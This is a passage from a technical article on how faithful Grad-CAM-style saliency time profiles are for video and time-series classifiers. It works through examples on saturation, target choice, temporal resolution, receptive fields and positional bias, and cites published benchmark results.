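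HiResCAM made the opposite error on the trained network, leaving blank some areas that the network could see. Its enlarged maps were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was invisible to the network. The two figures differ because features in the connected rows also depend on pixels further down. A blank stretch in a time profile can likewise include frames that the network used.

### Why average at all?

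Many newer variants still average gradients over the whole map. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) notes that CAM methods typically score channels by such pooled gradient statistics, which discards where in the map the gradient is strong. Cai points out that a single average weight may retain more usable content, because gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish, while the feature maps more dependably preserve the layout of the input. But Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that Grad-CAM gets its smooth maps by explaining a smoother stand-in for the network, which leaves an "explanation gap" between the stand-in and the network itself.

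Cai's measurements partly support averaging. One of them records how far the network's confidence drops when only the highlighted part of an image is kept. On VGG-16, the drop was 25.07% for HiResCAM and 22.44% for Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses one weight per channel. But a broader map keeps more of the image, so this measure favors the spreading that Draelos and Carin object to.

### Separate weights for each time step

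Mänttäri and colleagues' formula averages the gradient over space but not over time. The one-channel example has no spatial dimensions, so the formula gives the same result as HiResCAM, (5, −3, 0, 0), and the peak moves to the correct step.

With spatial axes, the repair is only partial. Suppose each frame has two positions:

| | Features | Weights | True contribution of the frame | Score with spatially averaged weights |
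|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 1, 3 | 5, −1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Frame B | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The average weight is 2 in both frames, so they tie, although frame B contributes four times as much. If the curve used each frame's maximum, frame A would rank first, with 6 against 4. Separate weights for each time step therefore give an exact curve when the network averages each frame over space before doing anything else. Otherwise, an exact curve requires HiResCAM, summed over the positions in each frame before the ReLU.

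### When later layers are nonlinear

All these guarantees depend on a linear path from the chosen layer to the logit. In a network with further nonlinear layers, the gradient is the slope at the current input, and multiplying it by the feature assumes that the slope stays constant as the feature falls to zero. Draelos and Carin state that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for such networks, which include those ending in two or more fully connected layers. The guarantees also don't cover many video classifiers that place a recurrent layer or attention after the feature maps.

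Suppose a detector needs two moments together, and its score is the product a₁ × a₂. If a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, the score is 6 and the gradients are 3 and 2. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, so it gives each step 6, for a total of twice the score. Sarpong and Commey list HiResCAM as complete at its layer, meaning that its values add up to the change in score from a reference, but this example shows that the property doesn't hold for every network.

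Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction for the score's curvature to Grad-CAM, which uses only its slope. Applying this correction to the product position by position gives 3 and 3, the exact Shapley values. The correction is only approximate for more complicated functions, and Cai found little practical gain from it at the layer before average pooling. On ResNet-50, a composite quality score was 78.64 for Grad-CAM and 78.77 for ShapleyCAM.

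If average pooling comes before a nonlinear layer, every time step in a channel still has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Both may still be wrong about how much each channel contributes, because the nonlinear layer's response to one channel can depend on another.

### Saturation

The clearest failure of the constant-slope assumption is saturation, as in the capped forgery detector described earlier, whose gradient is zero past the cap. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a similar score, y = min(1, a₁ + a₂) with a₁ = a₂ = 1. Removing both steps lowers the score from 1 to 0, yet Grad-CAM gives a blank map because the gradients are zero. Using separate weights or HiResCAM doesn't help, since both still multiply the activations by those zero gradients.

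A blank map at least signals that something is wrong. Partial saturation is more deceptive. Add a third step with a small linear effect:

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂) + 0.1 a₃

With all three values at 1, the score is 1.1. The gradients are 0, 0 and 0.1, so HiResCAM gives (0, 0, 0.1), and rescaling for display makes this a single full-height peak at step 3. Removing step 3 lowers the score to 1, while removing steps 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.1. Ordinary Grad-CAM, with the three values in one channel, would give a flat line.

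Shrikumar and colleagues also describe the opposite error. A unit that computes max(0, x − 10) outputs 0 until x passes 10. At x = 10.1 its output is 0.1, but gradient times input is 10.1. A time step that barely crosses such a threshold could therefore receive about a hundred times as much credit as it actually contributes, while the same step in a nearly identical clip with x = 9.9 would receive none.

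The DeepLIFT method avoids both problems by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input instead of using the slope. In the capped example, it gives each step a score of 0.5.

### Evidence against the class

The ReLU makes even an exact map inexact by removing negative contributions. In the one-channel example, the true contributions (5, −3, 0, 0) become (5, 0, 0, 0), which suggests a logit of 5 instead of 2. Step 2 disappears from the curve, although the classification would be far more confident without it. For someone investigating a borderline decision, step 2 may be the most important moment in the clip. Cai argues that the map before the ReLU should count as the original explanation.

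Some methods apply the ReLU earlier, which can change the ranking of the time steps that remain. Layer-CAM, for example, discards negative gradients before it adds up the channels. If two channels contribute +4 and −3 at one step, and +2 and 0 at another, the true totals are 1 and 2, but Layer-CAM gives 4 and 2 if the −3 comes from a negative gradient. Cai recommends applying the ReLU only after adding up the channels, as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do. In one of Cai's examples, methods with an earlier ReLU highlighted a cat and a dog when used to explain the class "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that was not in the picture.

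### Logit or probability?

Grad-CAM usually targets the logit of one class, but a classifier decides by comparing logits. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. Evidence that raises every logit equally can therefore dominate the map without affecting the decision.

Suppose a forgery detector has separate logits for "fake" and "genuine", and its input has two time steps. The first step adds 4 to both logits, and the second adds 2 to the "fake" logit only.

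| Target | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "fake" | 4 | 2 |
| Logit for "genuine" | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of "fake" | 0 | 0.21 |
| "Fake" logit minus "genuine" logit | 0 | 2 |

The map for the "fake" logit peaks at step 1, which has no influence on whether the clip counts as fake. The probability map correctly peaks at step 2. Its values follow from a formula that Cai proves for the maps before the ReLU, in which E_c is the logit map for class c and p_c its probability:

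E_c (probability) = p_c Σ p_k (E_c − E_k), over the other classes k

The probability map is therefore a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai found that Grad-CAM for the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted the dog, but Grad-CAM for the "tiger cat" probability did not.

The probability map fades when the network is nearly certain, because every other p_k is then close to zero. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, but the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Cai proposes using the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability as the target. This keeps the map from fading but brings back the shared evidence. In the forgery example, it gives about (4, 2.24), with the peak at step 1 again. For a detector with two classes, using the difference between the two logits as the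 target avoids both problems. If the detector has a single sigmoid output, the logit and probability maps differ only in height.

Researchers disagree about whether Grad-CAM should use gradients of the logits or of the softmax probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities for gradient-based methods, because two trainings of a network could produce the same probabilities with very different logit gradients. They make an exception for Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits because its probability gradients tend to vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that CAM methods performed better on probabilities. Lerma and Lucas also came across Grad-CAM programs that use probabilities although the original method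 specifies logits, so two people who run "Grad-CAM" on the same clip may be explaining different scores.

The choice of target also matters for networks that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking, rather than a class. These networks output a vector, and a final step discards its length. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) tested synthetic images where one half affected only the length, and standard attribution placed up to 72% of its total on that half. On real gaze data, they found that a version of Grad-CAM that ignores length picked out more influential pixels, and blanking the top 10% moved the prediction 44% further. But when predicting the 3D orientation of objects, a single score that ignored the discarded part of the output did much worse than a method that tracked every way the prediction could change.

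### Same predictions, different maps

Shared evidence can also change a map without changing the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily while leaving every probability unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, another image network. The alteration strongly distorted Grad-CAM maps computed from the logit but did not change those computed from the probability.

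Switching to probabilities does not protect against every misleading map. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered VGG-16 so that its Grad-CAM maps showed patterns the researchers had chosen, while its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.59% and its scores hardly changed. In one version, the maps looked normal unless the image contained a particular sticker, in which case they highlighted the sticker.

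Grad-CAM can credit the wrong time step even in a network with average pooling and a linear layer. The four-step example in the previous section had the map (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and a logit of 4. We can add a channel to that network that outputs (0, 16, 0, 0) for every clip, with a class weight of 1, and lower the bias by 4. The channel's average is 4, which cancels the change in bias, so the logit stays the same. But the map becomes (3, 4, 0.5, 0.5) and peaks at step 2. It still sums to the logit minus the bias, as the proof requires. Zeroing the new feature would lower the logit by 4, but no change to a clip can alter that feature.

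These results prove that a network's predictions do not determine its Grad-CAM maps, so good accuracy doesn't show that the maps are correct. An auditor has particular reason for caution when the model comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. The results don't show that ordinary training produces such networks, and the alterations Viering and colleagues made included changes to the architecture that an inspection could reveal. They write that Grad-CAM is not "broken" and has proved useful for normally trained models. They add that it relies on unknown assumptions about the network, so it is hard to rule out that ordinary training might violate them by accident.

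Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why ordinary gradients may still look sensible. A classifier's logits can be read as an implicit model of what each class typically looks like, and training may bring that model close to the real data. When they made the implicit model of an image network match the data more closely, the network's gradients became more structured and more explanatory. Weakening the match had the opposite effect. They studied gradients with respect to pixels, not Grad-CAM maps, but if the idea carries over, a peak in a logit-based time profile may mark a moment that is typical of the class, whether or not it helps distinguish that class from the others.

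## Can a coarse feature layer point to a single frame?

A coarse feature layer usually can't point to a single frame. A Grad-CAM time profile has only as many independent values as the chosen layer has time positions, and the last convolutional layer of many video classifiers has one or two. Each position also depends on many frames, so choosing a layer with more positions solves only part of the problem.

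### How the time axis shrinks

Pooling layers merge neighbouring positions into one. A convolution with a *stride* of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, which halves the number of outputs. These reductions multiply, so three halvings leave one position for every eight frames.

Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) designed C3D for 16-frame clips in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. Its first pooling layer keeps the number of time positions unchanged and each of the other four halves it, so two positions remain at the last convolution, just before the final pooling layer. R3D and R(2+1)D, which Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) compared in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, also reduce the number of time positions to an eighth, but they use strided convolutions.

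*SWAG-V* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2022) gives the final map sizes as 14×14×2 for C3D and 7×7×2 for I3D, R(2+1)D and ResNet3D, where the last number is the size in time. It also notes that enlarging such a map stretches each value across many frames.

Some versions have even fewer time positions. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) used R3D and R(2+1)D networks that reduce 16 frames to a 1×4×4 map. The map has only one time position, so every frame receives the same heatmap. The researchers say Grad-CAM fails to show change over time because it has no mechanism for temporal structure, but in these two networks the layer itself retains no variation over time. Grad-CAM still came second of six methods on UCF101, a set of action videos, in a test that restores pixels in order of importance.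 A good score on such a test is therefore not evidence that a method finds the right moments. The two versions of R(2+1)D also show that networks with the same name can have different numbers of time positions.

Frames can also be dropped before the first layer. The network in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) has two pathways. In one configuration, the Slow pathway takes 4 frames from a 64-frame stretch of video and the Fast pathway takes 32. Half of the original frames never enter the network, but a curve drawn over the full video still assigns them values.

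### Sixteen points from two numbers

Suppose the last layer has two time positions for a 16-frame clip, with scores of 4 and 20. To get a score for each frame, a program has to interpolate from these two values. A standard function for this is PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*. Its "nearest" mode copies the closest value, while its linear modes draw a straight line between values. The `align_corners` setting determines whether the two values sit at the ends of the clip or in the middle of each half.

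| Frame | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Linear, `align_corners` off | 4 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Linear, `align_corners` on | 4 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 20 |

The peak is a plateau over frames 9 to 16 in the first row and frames 13 to 16 in the second, and it is frame 16 alone in the third. The network's output is the same in all three. According to Debian's copy of PyTorch's *upsampling.py*, the setting was on by default up to version 0.3.1 and has been off since, so a software update alone could move the peak.

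If a layer has only two positions in time, linear interpolation between their values can't produce a peak in the middle. When the decisive event happens at frame 8, the curve will rise towards one end of the clip or stay flat. With more positions, the peak can fall in more places, but two events closer together than the spacing of the positions may merge into one. Mänttäri and colleagues enlarged their maps to examine what in specific frames contributed most to the class, although the values from their modified I3D were two frames apart.

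### Each position covers many frames

The *receptive field* of a feature-map position is the span of input that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its size r in a network whose layers follow one another in a single path:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

Here kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l. A filter three positions wide adds two frames to the receptive field in the first layer, but 16 frames after three halvings. Applied along C3D's time axis, the formula gives:

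| C3D layer | Time positions | Frames between positions | Receptive field in frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2a | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| conv3b | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| conv4b | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| conv5b (last) | 2 | 8 | 68 |

Both positions in the last layer can therefore depend on all 16 frames. I3D has a larger receptive field. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) report in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that it spans 11, 23, 59 and finally 99 frames at successive points in the network, which they trained on 64-frame clips.

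Because a feature can mix information from several frames, credit to a position in the layer is not necessarily credit to the frame with the same number. For example, a filter three frames wide might copy the frame after the one it is centred on, so a flash in frame 9 produces a high feature value at position 8. If average pooling and a linear layer follow, Grad-CAM correctly gives position 8 all the credit, and the plot shows a peak at frame 8. But blacking out frame 8 would not change the output, because the evidence is in frame 9.

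The formula gives the maximum span, but most of the influence usually comes from a narrower one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence within a receptive field approaches a bell curve in deep networks and is concentrated in a fraction of the full span. *Directional Temporal Modeling for Action Recognition* (2020) notes that 3D convolutional features tend to describe a local part of the clip even when their receptive fields cover all of it. C3D's two positions may therefore respond more to their own halves of the clip. The size of this effect depends on the trained weights, and an auditor can measure it by computing the gradient of each position with respect to each frame.

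### The ends of the clip and causal filters

Near the ends of a clip, filters reach past the first or last frame, and the network fills the gap with padding, usually zeros. Positions near an end therefore combine fewer real frames with more padding than positions in the middle of a long clip. In C3D's last convolutional layer, for example, the receptive field of the first time position starts 30 frames before the clip begins and extends 22 frames past its end.

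Padding also determines where a receptive field is centred. In R3D, filters three positions wide with one position of padding on each side centre the last layer's two receptive fields at frames 1 and 9. PyTorch's default interpolation places the two values at frames 4.5 and 12.5, each 3.5 frames too late. In C3D, unpadded pooling windows two positions wide put the centres at 4.5 and 12.5, so the same default is correct.

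*Causal* convolutions, common in systems that process a signal as it arrives, put all their padding before the start so that no output depends on the future. Each feature then summarises the current step and earlier ones, so an event shows up late in the profile. Wang and colleagues' time-series network has filters 8, 5 and 3 steps wide. If they were causal, each feature would cover its own step and the 13 before it, and the centre of that span would be 6.5 steps earlier than the point where a plot would draw the feature's score. Trędowicz and colleagues correct for such an offset in VideoMamba, though there the offset is mainly between neighbouring patches of the same frame.

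### Keeping the time axis

The most direct remedy is a network that never downsamples in time. In *Visual explanation for video recognition*, Goyal (2017) extended ResNet-50, an image network, with filters three frames wide and a temporal stride of 1, so the last convolutional layer had 16 time positions for 16 input frames. The network reached 51.1% accuracy on 40 classes of everyday hand actions, compared with 36.2% in the paper that introduced the dataset. Goyal did not report a strided version of the same network, so the result doesn't show how keeping the full time axis affected accuracy.

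Goyal computed Grad-CAM maps for 14 sample videos and concluded from their appearance that the model mostly followed the relevant object over time. That may be right, but Goyal reports no test of whether the highlighted frames mattered, and also warns that the 16 positions are "not uncorrelated in time". ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and even one temporal filter of width three in each would give a receptive field of 33 frames, so every position could depend on the entire clip.

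Time resolution and receptive field are separate design choices. *Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022), a survey of networks that label every frame, describes one type that keeps full time resolution while using *dilated* filters. These filters skip more and more positions to cover longer spans. A Grad-CAM curve from such a network has a value for each frame, but each value can depend on a very long stretch of video.

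A network can also keep the receptive field short. Tran, Wang and colleagues compared 18-layer networks on 16-frame clips from Kinetics, a video dataset of 400 human actions. In the mixed networks MC2 and MC3, only the early layers combine information across time. The later layers process each time position separately and keep the number of positions the same. The receptive fields below follow from the formula above.

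| Network | Final time positions | Receptive field in frames | Accuracy on single clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-R2D (frames processed separately) | 16 | 1 | 50.3% |
| MC2 | 16 | 3 | 53.1% |
| MC3 | 16 | 11 | 53.7% |
| R3D | 2 | 109 | 52.5% |
| R(2+1)D | 2 | 109 | 56.8% |

MC2 was slightly more accurate than R3D, although each of its final positions covers only three frames. It also ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is exact at that layer, and a peak would narrow the evidence to three neighbouring frames. For a detector that people will need to audit, this precision is worth the drawbacks. MC2 was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than R(2+1)D, needs more computation in its later layers than a strided network, and can relate events more than three frames apart only by adding up their evidence. That last limit would matter more for tasks that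 depend on the order of events.

SlowFast keeps 32 time positions throughout its Fast pathway and limits the computation by giving that pathway fewer channels, typically an eighth of the Slow pathway's. The Fast pathway takes about 20% of the total computation. Both pathways feed the classifier, so a curve from the Fast pathway alone omits whatever the Slow pathway adds to the logit.

### Using an earlier layer

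An auditor who can't redesign the network can compute Grad-CAM from an earlier layer. In C3D, moving from the last convolution to conv3b raises the number of time positions from two to eight and cuts the receptive field from 68 frames to 14.

The earlier layer's features don't include anything the network computes afterwards. A feature in conv3b might respond to a moving edge, while later layers combine several such features over time to distinguish a door opening from a door closing. The early map can highlight the moving edge, but it can't show that the decision depended on the order of two door positions. The later layers affect the map only through the channel weights.

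Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's weights as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network. After conv3b, the rest of C3D includes four more convolutions, three pooling layers and two fully connected layers, so the constant-slope assumption has to hold across much more of the network. In image ResNets, they found that Grad-CAM became significantly worse at telling classes apart at earlier layers with different output dimensions. Those layers are often where an auditor would gain resolution. A peak that appears in both the early and the late map is more credible than one that appears only in the early map, but a removal test is still needed.

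### Overlapping clips and input-level scores

Another option is to run the classifier on overlapping clips and combine their curves. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues overlapped 16-frame clips by eight frames to build a description of a longer video. For a finer time profile, one could start a clip at every frame and average each frame's scores, which takes about 16 times as much computation as using clips that don't overlap.

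The averaged curve has more distinct values but isn't necessarily sharper. If one brief event at frame 20 drives the score, every clip that contains it may respond. The first of these clips starts at frame 5 and the last ends at frame 35, so the averaged curve can have a hump 31 frames wide. The curves also have to be averaged before any rescaling, since normalised curves from different clips aren't comparable. If the classifier doesn't normally use overlapping clips, some of the curves explain predictions it would never have made.

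*What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coarse layer by scoring the input directly. It studies detectors that mark the start and end of actions in long videos. The detectors use layers whose positions are 1, 2, 4 or more input steps apart. The method restores input steps in many random orders and averages each step's effect on the output. For one detector, explaining the class scores of 199 detections took about three hours. Each input step is still a feature computed from a short snippet of video, not a single frame, and neighbouring snippets carry overlapping evidence.

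They also found that a profile of the class score is a poor guide to where an action begins or ends. When they replaced the steps next to a predicted boundary, the profile ranked the resulting changes in the class score fairly well, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.75, but its correlations with how far the boundary moved were between −0.27 and 0.07. The edges of a peak therefore aren't a reliable guide to the detector's start and end times, even when the time resolution is fine.

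### What to report with a time profile

Anyone publishing a time profile should state the layer, its number of time positions, its receptive field and the interpolation used. Plotting the values from before interpolation as separate points, each with a bar showing its receptive field, would make most of this visible.

For C3D, the note could read "conv5b; 2 time positions for 16 frames; receptive field 68 frames, covering the whole clip; linear interpolation, `align_corners` off." A reader would then know that a peak at frame 14 means only that the second time position had a larger value than the first.

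## Does the peak come from the clip or from the network's design?

A time profile can peak at the same position in clip after clip because of how the network or the saliency method handles time. This *positional bias* is easy to miss in a single clip, since a viewer can find something important at almost any moment. Four checks help expose it without removing frames: randomising the network's weights, changing the target class, feeding in noise, and comparing the maps with maps that ignore the input.

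### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that explains its decisions should change when random numbers replace those weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomising image networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

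Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a sharper pixel-level map, failed because its maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. But Grad-CAM's pass depended partly on how similarity was measured. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, a measure called structural similarity grouped Grad-CAM with the methods that failed.

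Passing the randomization test shows only that the map depends on the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uninformative noise scores very well, because two random maps don't resemble each other. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, found that random maps also scored high on time series.

A faithful map may also keep some of its shape after randomization. If the test randomizes only the layers after the chosen one, the feature maps stay the same and only Grad-CAM's channel weights change. A time step where every channel is zero therefore scores zero before and after. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation, which had previously failed the test, passed a modified version with specially designed tasks.

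### Changing the target class

The next check is to compute the map for another class on the same clip. If the two maps look alike, they may show where the network found activity of any kind and have little to do with the class. Löffler and colleagues compared maps for the most and least likely classes, using nine methods on two kinds of convolutional time-series network. They found that Grad-CAM's maps differed the most between classes, but warned that this result means little unless the method is also faithful.

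The choice of the second class affects the outcome. The runner-up is often a similar action, such as another racket sport, that shares real evidence with the predicted class, so similar maps may be correct. A randomly chosen class gives a clearer test. For a forgery detector with a single output, the check is uninformative because, before the ReLU, the map for "genuine" is the map for "fake" with its signs reversed.

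### Profiles that peak at the first frame

Trędowicz and colleagues measured positional bias in three sizes of VideoMamba, a state-space video model. They used three datasets: Something-Something v2, whose classes are ways of handling objects; Kinetics-400; and COIN, instructional videos with the steps of each procedure marked. The model received 16 frames per clip, or 32 for COIN.

The researchers compared their own method, READ, with Layer-CAM, integrated gradients and MambaLRP, but not with Grad-CAM itself. Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that gives every position its own weight, and MambaLRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. The table gives the percentage of clips whose time profile peaked at the first frame, with 300 clips per row.

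| Dataset | Model | Chance | Layer-CAM | Integrated gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | tiny | 6.2 | 29.0 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| | small | 6.2 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 35.7 | 6.7 |
| | medium | 6.2 | 89.0 | 18.3 | 28.0 | 8.3 |
| Kinetics-400 | tiny | 6.2 | 36.7 | 26.0 | 44.3 | 12.3 |
| | small | 6.2 | 86.7 | 14.7 | 67.0 | 28.0 |
| | medium | 6.2 | 87.3 | 25.3 | 55.0 | 26.3 |
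| COIN | tiny | 3.1 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| | small | 3.1 | 71.7 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 3.7 |
| | medium | 3.1 | 67.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 1.0 |

For the small model on Kinetics-400, Layer-CAM's profile peaked at the first frame in 86.7% of clips, against 6.2% by chance. On the same model and dataset, integrated gradients put the peak there in only 14.7% of clips. A first-frame peak in a Layer-CAM profile therefore does not by itself show that the model recognized the action from the opening frame.

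### How the scan order favours early frames

VideoMamba cuts each frame into patches and lines them up in one long sequence, frame by frame. The sequence starts with a *class token*, the only token passed to the classifier. Each block scans the sequence in both directions. In the forward scan, the class token comes before all the frames, so it picks up nothing from them. The backward scan starts at the last frame and ends at the class token, so the first frame is the last one processed before the class token.

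At each step of a scan, the running state decays a little and then takes in new information:

contribution of a patch to the final state = information added at that patch × product of all later decay factors

If the state kept 90% of its contents per frame, information in the last of 16 frames would decay over 15 more frames than the same information in the first, and would reach the class token at 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the strength. The actual retention rate varies with the input and the channel, but the first frame always has the shortest path, so any score that grows with the amount of information reaching the class token will tend to peak at the first frame.

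READ calculates this contribution for each patch and estimates how much it raises or lowers the class logit. Decay shrinks evidence for and against the class equally, so a signed score doesn't necessarily favour early frames. READ also divides each frame's score by the square root of the amount that could have arrived from that position, regardless of the frame's content, so part of its resistance to the bias is built into the method.

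The calculation is exact within each block but approximate for the whole network, because it ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the network with each block's gate, a multiplier applied after the scan, fixed at its values from another clip. The prediction matched the other clip's in 88% of pairs on Something-Something v2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they transferred the scan's coefficients but not the gate, the prediction matched the other clip's in at most 2% of pairs. They take the result as support for READ, which includes the gate in its formula. But READ treats the gate as a fixed multiplier, so it also doesn't trace which frames set the gate's value.

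### Noise clips

A clip of pure noise contains no event, so the average profile over many noise clips should be flat. Trędowicz and colleagues used 40 such clips and correlated each frame's score with its position in the clip. A negative correlation means scores fall as the clip goes on.

On Kinetics-400, the correlation was −0.50 for Layer-CAM, −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ. On Something-Something v2, it was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ, close to the 0.04 of a random map. READ therefore removed the correlation on Something-Something v2 but only reduced it on Kinetics-400, which is consistent with its first-frame peaks.

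The noise test can't show whether the slope comes from a bias in the method or from the network itself, because VideoMamba still assigns a class to noise and may rely on early frames to do so. Either way, the slope doesn't come from an event in the clip. An auditor can plot the average noise profile beside a real clip's profile and be suspicious of any peak that appears in both.

### A biased profile can pass the other checks

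Layer-CAM easily passed the weight-randomisation check, but passing doesn't rule out positional bias. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between its maps before and after randomisation was only 0.039 to 0.091.

One reason is that the correlation covers the whole map, and the time profile is only a small part of it. Suppose the same slope over time makes up 5% of the variance in each of two maps and the rest is independent noise. The maps then correlate at 0.05. VideoMamba has 196 patches per frame, and averaging over them removes most of the noise, so the two time profiles correlate at about 0.91. Real maps have less independent noise than this, but an auditor interested in the time profile should randomise the weights and compare the profiles.

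The class check did reveal a problem with Layer-CAM. Its maps for the predicted class and a random class correlated at 0.70 to 0.77 in all nine settings, so much of each map had little to do with the class. READ did well, with correlations within 0.06 of zero, and so did MambaLRP, with correlations within 0.14. Yet MambaLRP's profiles peaked at the first frame in 67% of Kinetics-400 clips with the small model, so a method can pass both the weight check and the class check and still favour certain moments.

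### Better than random, and worse than random

Trędowicz and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore frames in order of saliency and track the classifier's score. They subtracted the deletion result from the insertion result, so higher values are better. For COIN, they checked whether the profile's peak fell inside the annotated step. These are the results for the small model:

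| Method | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN | Peak inside the COIN step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | 44.3% |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 17.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 46.0% |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 47.3% |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 53.3% |

Layer-CAM beat a random ordering on all three datasets in the first test, with scores from 0.049 to 0.095. Yet its peak fell inside the annotated step much less often than a random peak did, including for the tiny model (37.0% against 50.3%) and the medium one (20.3% against 52.0%).

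The two results are compatible because the deletion and insertion score depends on the order of all the frames, while the step test depends only on the top frame. A misplaced top frame lowers the deletion and insertion score only slightly if the rest of the order is useful. Layer-CAM put the top frame at the start in 71.7% of COIN clips, and an instructional video is unlikely to open in the middle of the annotated step. A peak outside the step doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful, since the network may recognise the task from other frames. But Layer-CAM's peak usually doesn't mark the moment of the action.

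READ's results are better but uneven. Annotated steps cover about half of the sampled frames, so random peaks should land inside them about 50% of the time. READ's peaks did so in 53.3% of 300 clips, which is barely above chance. The tiny and medium models did better, at 59.3% and 58.3%. On the deletion and insertion tests, MambaLRP beat READ on Something-Something v2 at every model size and on all three datasets with the tiny model. READ's practical advantage is that it needs no backward pass. On the medium model, it added 125 milliseconds per clip, compared with 194 for Layer-CAM and 2,017 for integrated gradients.

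A control that ignores the input shows how high a method could score without explaining anything. Trędowicz and colleagues used a fixed map centred on the picture. On Something-Something v2, its brightest point fell inside an annotated hand or object in 70% of frames, compared with 66% for Layer-CAM, because the action tends to happen near the middle. For time profiles, a useful control would always rank the frames in order from first to last. If it did as well as Layer-CAM on the deletion and insertion tests, Layer-CAM's ranking would have no clear advantage over one based on position alone.

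All these figures come from one architecture, and Grad-CAM could behave differently on that architecture. The version with one weight per channel for the whole clip would lose any slope in the gradients but keep a slope in the feature values. The version with separate weights for each time step would keep both.

### Fading saliency in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can have the opposite bias, toward late time steps. An LSTM classifier often uses only the network's final state. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the gradient for an early time step is a product with one factor for each later step. The size of these factors depends mainly on the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much memory the network keeps. If each factor were 0.9, the gradient would shrink to about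 0.5% of its original size over 50 steps.

The test used artificial series of 100 time steps. Each was noise, except for a block of informative values near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. A score from 0 to 1 measured the overlap between the gradient map and the informative block.

| Informative block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap with the LSTM's map |
|---|---|---|
| Early (steps 0–30) | 53.4% | 0.000 |
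| Middle (steps 30–70) | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Late (steps 70–100) | 100.0% | 0.019 |

The early block is weak evidence against the maps. The LSTM did barely better than guessing, so it hadn't learned to use the block, and even a faithful map would not have highlighted it. The middle block is much stronger evidence, because the network classified almost every series correctly but its map did not highlight the block at all.

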